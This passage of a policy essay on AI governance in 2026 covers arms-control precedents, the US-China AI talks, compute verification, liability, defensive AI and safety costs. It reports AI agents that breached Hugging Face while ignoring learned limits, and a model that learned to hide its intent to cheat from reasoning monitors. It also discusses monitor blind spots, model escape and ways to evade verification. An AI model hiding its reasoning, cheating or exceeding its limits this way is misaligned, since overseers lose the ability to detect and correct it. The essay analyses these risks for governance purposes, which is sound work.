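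Later agreements were less restrictive and easier to check. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground, where detection was much harder. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

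In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, although the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Most of these limits came only after the superpowers had built enough weapons to destroy each other. Limits on AI may have to come earlier, because a first disaster might leave nobody in a position to negotiate.

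#### Heritable gene editing

Scientists can edit the genes of a human embryo so that the resulting person passes the changes on. A country that did this well might one day have healthier or more capable citizens, so it has some reason to try. No worldwide treaty forbids it. Yet *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020), a review of national policies, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

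People have developed gene editing while restricting its most controversial use, editing embryos that will become babies. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody had been checking his laboratory, and the world found out mainly because he wanted credit for his work. Researchers kept developing gene editing for other purposes, and in 2023 regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood cells.

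#### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut production of the chemicals. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it came to support international limits, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The protocol banned members from trading the chemicals with countries that did not join, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch.

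Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. The parties could correct the violation because they could detect it from outside the country and because the damage built up slowly.

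### Which case AI resembles

| What mattered in these cases | Where it helped or hurt | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers of something essential | Helped with CFCs and nuclear material | Similar, because few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| Signs that outsiders can detect | Helped with missiles and CFCs, and were missing with germs | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
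| An affordable substitute | Helped with CFCs | Existing models and specialised AI can replace only part of what more capable models would do |
| A military advantage for cheaters | Hurt nuclear control | Potentially very large |
| A lead that an agreement might make permanent | Helped to sink the Baruch Plan | Present, because American developers are ahead |
| Peaceful work that can hide forbidden work | Hurt the ban on biological weapons | Present, because the same chips serve customers and train new models |
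| Moral disapproval | Helped with gene editing | Growing, but many people also use AI every day |

AI's supply chain resembles those that made some earlier technologies easier to restrict, but the incentives to keep developing it are closer to those in the harder cases. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because ozone loss would have harmed every country, including any that cheated. Losing control of AI would also harm every country, but a government that doubts this danger sees AI mainly as a way to gain power, as both superpowers saw the atomic bomb in 1946.

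These cases are strong evidence that valuable technologies can sometimes be limited. They give less support to an immediate halt in AI development, which would be closer to the Baruch Plan than to the narrower agreements that succeeded later. A limit that covers only the most dangerous training and leaves both sides with profitable AI industries has better precedents.

### Whether China is racing

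In a 2017 plan, the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek has said the company is pursuing AGI, and in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence. The state is also funding a domestic chip industry so that American export controls can't hold the country back.

China has spent much less than the United States. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that AI investment in China would reach at most $98 billion that year, including government money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data,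 and China about 15 percent. Chinese developers have stayed close behind with far fewer chips, partly by publishing and sharing their methods, which a state would not normally allow in a secret race for military dominance.

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

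China already requires approval for public chatbots, mostly to control what they say, so its government has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, also lists the loss of human control as a risk.

Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet case shows. China's calls for cooperation may also be self-interested, because the country that is behind gains the most when everybody slows down. Most likely, China is competing hard to build and sell useful AI and has not yet committed to reaching superintelligence regardless of expense or risk. That could change if its leaders came to believe the Americans were about to succeed.

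Bessent's claim that China won't pause is an untested prediction, because neither government is known to have offered the other a specific limit on how fast it develops AI. Some Americans say they would regulate AI if it weren't for China. Grace argues that if this is true, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to accept.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent, eight days after saying the United States couldn't pause, was open to discussing shared risks with China.

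On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. They kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

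US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue with China in a speech in November. The two governments can exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, China might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick and credible explanation could stop it from retaliating. But the channel relies on each side to report its own failures, and OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

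Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) adds that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. The agreement also covers only military decisions, so a civilian model in a company's data centre could escape without anyone violating it.

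Trump and Xi also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews reports that the two presidents took opposite positions on international rules the same day (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). These disputes matter for any future limit because control over chips is both the main American advantage in the race and the most promising basis for verification.

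### How to check that everyone is keeping to a limit

Some limits on AI development are much easier to check than others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* mentions taxes on AI output, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training. Satellites could show whether a country was building large new data centres. Checking a pause in training is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

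Inspectors could begin by recording every advanced AI chip at the factory and tracking it to its buyer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A chip could later show roughly where it was by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. If the answer came back within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light.

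They would also look for undeclared data centres. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs large power lines and cooling systems, which are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But a site with 1,000 chips uses about 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

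Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check whether the records matched the snapshots. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips were breaking the rules, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

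The hardest technical problem is to verify compliance with an agreement without exposing secrets, since neither country would let its rival's inspectors read its best model's weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A device could, for instance, report only whether a data centre had kept to the rules. They conclude that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI with these methods, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

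Relying on whistleblowers requires much less new technology. A defector exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, when satellites could not. A frontier AI project also needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk.

#### What would defeat verification

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own AI chips, though they are less advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells. The more chips China can make, the more an agreement depends on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

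Better training methods would slowly make small secret projects more dangerous. Suppose an open project with 1 million chips could train a dangerous model in six months. A secret project with 50,000 chips would need ten years with the same methods. But if new methods tripled each chip's effective output every year, the secret project would need only a little over two years. After five years of such progress, about 4,000 chips could train the same model in six months. Rendall and colleagues expect that improved algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, regardless of what states agree to.

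Changes in how developers train models make cheating harder to spot. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time attempting tasks. To an observer who sees only a data centre's electricity use or network traffic, this looks much like serving customers. A state could also tamper with monitoring devices on its own territory. Inspecting data centres could not recover model weights that someone had already stolen or published.

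Verification is therefore most useful for catching very large training projects, and it would work best in the next few years, while dangerous models still need huge numbers of chips. The two governments would have to start building the equipment well before they agreed on a limit, because neither is likely to accept one it cannot check.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have tried to act without the two largest AI powers, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or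 common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The UN could give smaller countries a say in the rules, which talks between the US and China do not. But it can't force either government to accept inspectors, and both can veto Security Council action. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade both governments.

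## Whether safety is possible without blocking anyone

None of the international agreements of 2026 lets anyone stop a dangerous deployment. But people might keep control of AI without that power. AI could spread slowly enough for existing institutions to manage it. Customers, courts and insurers could make carelessness too expensive, or defenders could use their own AI to contain dangerous systems. Alignment could also take so little time and money that even a developer in a hurry would do it. If any of these proved reliable, safety would not require the power to block a deployment.

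### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will change society slowly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that a better model has little effect on the economy until companies build products with it and organisations learn to use those products.

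Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

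In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how such tools take a long time to improve because developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions, and people may not want to be test subjects. Even successful tools don't always replace workers quickly. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55 percent more radiologists since Hinton said that people should stop training them.

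Narayanan and Kapoor consider arms races an old problem with known solutions. American meatpackers, steamboat operators, mine owners and garment makers once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered most of the harm. Regulation ended these races by making the companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want separate rules for each industry that uses AI. They also see little reason for countries to race to deploy AI carelessly, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison with nuclear power suits a faulty medical tool much better than an agent that can attack computers abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and don't count cyberattacks on other countries as accidents.

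Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that humans can keep control of AI because they distinguish its capability from its power. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but its power to change the world also depends on the access people give it. Operators can limit a system to the files and tools it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

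The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues for resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, because attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are likely to fail. It argues that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gains a few months at most, because open models are only a few months behind the best ones. Governments could instead use the money and effort to screen orders for synthetic DNA, reward people who report software flaws, and help hospitals and power companies use AI to find their own weaknesses.

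Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this approach has limits. Attackers can use a new model immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives no protection against them. Resilience also needs many agencies and companies to work together, which they think the US government does badly. Some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, would make a superintelligent system harder to control if someone built one.

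#### How the view fared in 2026

*AI as Normal Technology* assumed that AI's risks would come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress inside the laboratories mattered less. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that they paid too little attention to development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

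Kapoor and Narayanan think much of their view has held up. Rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, which is what the two would expect if dangerous abilities develop gradually. That is a fair description of the known cases, although Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own. They also argue that control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They now want developer liability for what agents do, more investment in controlling agents, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

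*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. McKee therefore suggests that such standards might require a named person to be responsible for each important decision, a supervisor to have the authority to stop the system, and companies to publish how long they take to build each system and how long they take to check it. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms of this kind and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the others. But a company that adopts such a rule by itself can also drop it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

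A more basic objection is that AI may progress too fast for any of these institutions to keep up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models that can do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. If AI agents could design, test and build their successors without people, the slow pace of change in hospitals and factories would no longer limit how quickly AI itself improved.

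The two sides have agreed on what would settle much of this dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI won't be a normal technology if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that already looks too cautious.

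The best early test of the normal technology view is how much AI research still depends on people. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had needed human help at least once in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully in four to eight hours. Researchers also rarely let the agents do high-level planning. If agents begin to do both without help and progress then speeds up sharply, that will be strong evidence against the normal technology view. If agents no longer need help but progress remains steady because experiments, chips and real-world testing take time, the view will be much better supported.

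### Customers, courts and insurers

Even a developer that cares only about profit has reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unreliable products and people who are harmed can sue. For these incentives to be enough, customers must be able to tell which systems are safe, courts must be able to trace harm to the developer, and the developer must be able to pay. *Radical Optionality* concedes that leaving safety to the market has some merit.

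Self-driving cars are encouraging evidence that the market can reward safety. Of the four companies that *AI as Normal Technology* compares, Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety record and did better in the market. Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks, and neither survived as an independent competitor. But Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, so the market rewarded safety partly because regulators could take unsafe cars off the road.

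Aviation is fiercely competitive and extremely safe. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airlines lose customers after crashes, and manufacturers face large claims. But as Lawfare points out, the Federal Aviation Administration also has to approve a new aircraft before it flies.

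The Boeing 737 MAX shows why regulatory approval matters and how it can fail. Boeing developed the plane under pressure from a rival Airbus model, and American regulators approved it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the plane. Boeing lost about $20 billion. The prospect of such losses had not made the company careful enough, but regulators could at least keep the plane grounded while Boeing fixed it.

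Liability works best when harm is frequent and small enough to pay for. In this illustration, a developer is worth $500 billion, and courts always make it pay for the harm it causes, up to that amount.

| | Common failures | A rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of events a year | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Damage from each event | $1 million | $10 trillion |
| Society's expected loss a year | $1 billion | $100 billion |
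| Developer's expected loss a year | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The developer has good reason to spend up to $1 billion a year preventing common failures. But it can lose only $500 billion in a catastrophe, so a 1 percent annual chance of one costs it $5 billion a year on average. Spending $20 billion a year to remove that risk would be well worth it for society but would lose money for shareholders. And after a permanent loss of control, there might be no working court to sue in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company's bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had "take[n] down civilization with it", though they see this mainly as a reason to prevent companies from becoming so powerful.

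Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because insurers can also run out of money. Insurers would not fully cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear power station, so the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay. The limit is now about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Japanese government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost. AI worries insurers for a similar reason. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

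Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system did $10 million of damage in an accident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The developer would owe an extra $1 billion, which it could pay because the $1 trillion loss had not happened. This could restore much of the missing incentive. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts cannot do reliably. The extra payment would also be 100 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damage. Weil's approach would therefore probably need new legislation.

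Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns against broad rules that don't target the point where a risk arises. Liability fits that standard well because a developer pays only when its system causes harm. It would be a plausible substitute for a power to block if courts made developers pay for the harm that a breach like the one at Hugging Face could have caused, and if insurers then charged careless developers enough to change how they work. If courts award damages only for the actual harm, companies will still pay almost nothing for the largest risks they create.

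### Defence by other AI systems

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He called this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include secure software, better vaccines and ventilation that removes germs from the air. If such defences were good enough, a dangerous AI system could not do much damage, and nobody would need the authority to block it.

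Buterin was less confident about this in a follow-up essay in January 2025, because very capable AI might arrive before the defences did. He favoured liability as the first response, with a "soft pause" if that proved too weak. For this pause, large AI chips would need weekly electronic signatures from several international bodies to keep running. These bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding their signatures. Even Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, therefore wants an unusually broad power to block held in reserve.

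Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and writes that people have a "narrow window" to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Some earlier technology supports the idea that defenders can gain more than attackers from the same tools. For example, fuzzers, which are programs that feed other programs huge numbers of strange inputs, have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because software companies have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

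That precedent is less reassuring if attackers get the tools before defenders have finished using them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software first, but they had this head start only because Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. If a comparable open model appeared after six months and a hospital needed nine months to fix its systems, the hospital would be exposed for three months. Defence by AI therefore works best when developers delay releasing dangerous models, voluntarily or under orders.

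#### Attacks in late 2026

Official reports from late 2026 suggest that attackers are already using AI on a large scale. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. They used existing methods, but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

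The British finding partly supports the optimists, because defenders already know how to stop most of these attacks. But many organisations had not taken the necessary steps, even after months of warnings. Most of the attacks also involved people misusing AI, so they are weak evidence of whether defences would stop a capable system with aims of its own.

There are also reasons to doubt the most alarming predictions. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) discusses an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for a cyberattack that could shut down banking, the internet or even power and water within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that people in cybersecurity policy have made similar predictions for thirty years, and that journalists treat the existence of the scenario as evidence that it is likely.

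Tests of AI attackers have improved, but they leave out defenders. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The models ran without safeguards, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. A more useful experiment would repeat the test against AI defenders with the same budget and a few weeks to prepare. If the attackers still won most of the time, the case for relying on defence would be much weaker.

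In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan thought automated tools for finding flaws tended to help defenders more than attackers. They now think it plausible that better agents will upset that balance, and they want urgent action even though the evidence is uncertain.

#### Why biology may be different

In principle, software defenders can work as fast as attackers. They can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines within hours. They can also test the fix on a copy of the system and restore damaged files from a backup. Old equipment in hospitals and power stations is much harder to fix.

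Nobody can update human bodies that way. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus infects two others after five days, and nobody changes their behaviour. Ten initial cases would lead to about 10 million new infections in the twentieth round, 100 days later. An international programme aims to develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about this asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, but is more hopeful that defence can keep up in cybersecurity.

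Defenders have one advantage in biology, where an attacker has to do physical work before any harm occurs. That work takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can check who is ordering dangerous DNA. Defence in biology therefore depends heavily on prevention, while software companies can more often recover after an attack. A misaligned AI system could also look for the weakest defence, so excellent cybersecurity would not make up for poor screening of DNA orders.

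#### Whether AI systems would check one another

If many developers have systems of similar strength, those systems might hold each other in check, as rival states sometimes do. One company's AI could detect and stop an attack by another's. In July, Hugging Face's AI agents helped detect OpenAI's, which is evidence for this view.

But checks among systems work only if the systems fail in different ways. Three monitors that each miss 10 percent of attacks will all miss the same attack only once in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but could all miss one in ten if they share the same blind spot. OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of similar models, and the few that resisted the attack on Hugging Face did not stop it. Systems from different companies might fail more independently, though developers use similar data and training methods. Even a stable balance among AI systems could leave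 people with little influence, as on the gradual route to loss of control.

### The safety tax

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. If the tax is low enough, companies will accept it even in a race.

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its rival, and each needs a year to build a new system without precautions. If precautions add 10 percent to the leader's development time, it will finish about five weeks later but still be first. If they add 50 percent, it will finish six months later, three months behind its rival. A developer with no lead would fall behind with even the smaller delay unless its rival were delayed too.

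The best evidence for a low safety tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI used this method to make its GPT-3 model follow instructions. The additional training took less than 2 percent of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The safety tax was effectively negative, and competitors adopted the method voluntarily.

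Alignment research may also depend on more capable models. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, supporters of racing argue that researchers need powerful systems to study and that those systems could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI would slow alignment research too. This argument is stronger against a complete halt than against blocking a particular unsafe deployment, since researchers could still study a model that the public could not use.

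#### What safety has cost recently

The measured burden of safety measures varies widely. In early 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that screened its models' conversations for help with dangerous weapons. They increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later, Amodei said such classifiers made up close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models, so the expense apparently fell quickly.

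Other safety measures have greater drawbacks. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained an open reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Its accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 7 percentage points with one set of training examples and by about 31 with another that made it much safer. Frontier developers have better methods, so their models would probably lose less accuracy. But OpenAI's monitoring still requires roughly 20 percent more computing, and its stricter security rules delayed research in August. OpenAI said that "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first.

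These delays might save time later. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slower development is smoother and therefore faster overall. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, because better containment in the spring might have avoided weeks of pauses in the summer and autumn. A company may still be unconvinced if it expects its rival to release a better model next month.

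Companies sometimes skip safety precautions even when they add little burden. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but was not running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Reducing the burden makes companies more likely to take precautions, but someone still has to decide to use them each time.

#### Whether current methods would keep working

All these figures are for methods that work reasonably well on current models. If the methods stop working on more capable models, the figures will be little help in estimating what it would take to make those models safe.

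Pachocki describes weaknesses in both of the main approaches to alignment. Developers can reward a model for behaving well during reinforcement learning, but it may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. OpenAI's agents avoided manipulating people during the Hugging Face attack, yet they ignored other limits they had learned in different settings. Developers can instead use carefully chosen training data to give a model a generally good character. If they then train it intensively on very hard goals, it may learn to reason its way around those good intentions.

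Monitoring models' written reasoning is meant to reveal such failures, but Pachocki gives three reasons why it is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down. Punishing models for bad thoughts may not stop the behavior. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model trained this way could learn to hide its intention to cheat and continue cheating. They suggested that developers might have to leave the reasoning alone even if training it would improve the model, a sacrifice they called a "monitorability tax."

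Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But progress in alignment may not keep up with progress in intelligence. Kapoor and colleagues agree that alignment is unsolved and that it should not be the only defence against misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to remain useful, but their co-authors expect most of them to fail once AI is much more capable than people.

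Outside evaluators could measure how much extra money and time it takes to bring several generations of frontier models up to the same safety standard. They would also have to look for failures that the developers' own tests had missed. If the extra money and time stayed at a few percent and such failures became rare, developers would have little reason to skip the work. If each generation needed new methods and longer delays, the companies under the most competitive pressure would probably be the first to stop doing it.

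## What a power to block could cost

If the companies under the most pressure are the first to skip safety work, a body with the power to block their systems could force them to do that work. Premise 5 also requires that this power do more good than harm. Officials could use it against companies they dislike, it would delay useful systems, and some versions of it might make AI more dangerous.

### How the Pentagon treated a critic

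Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. This label, which the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries, stops defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

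Everyone else could still use Claude, so the designation was much narrower than a power to block. But it shows how officials can use a security power against a developer that disagrees with them.

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of the designations on 26 March. In August the court ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

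In the other case, an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation while the judges considered it. MeriTalk quotes them as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the law required less intrusive measures, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

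The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing national-security work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two decisions concern different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but an official who loses under one law may be able to do much the same thing under another. The reasoning in the September ruling also creates a problem for AI safety, because every developer can change how its model behaves, including through safety training. If a developer's ability to make its model refuse a task counts as a security risk, officials could use a power meant for unsafe models against a developer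 they consider too cautious.

A decision to block an AI system can look like revenge even when it is honest. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, it had no published standard for its decision, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part. Favouritism would be even harder to detect. If developers needed a licence for each release, an official could approve a friend's model in a week and delay a critic's for three months without ever refusing it.

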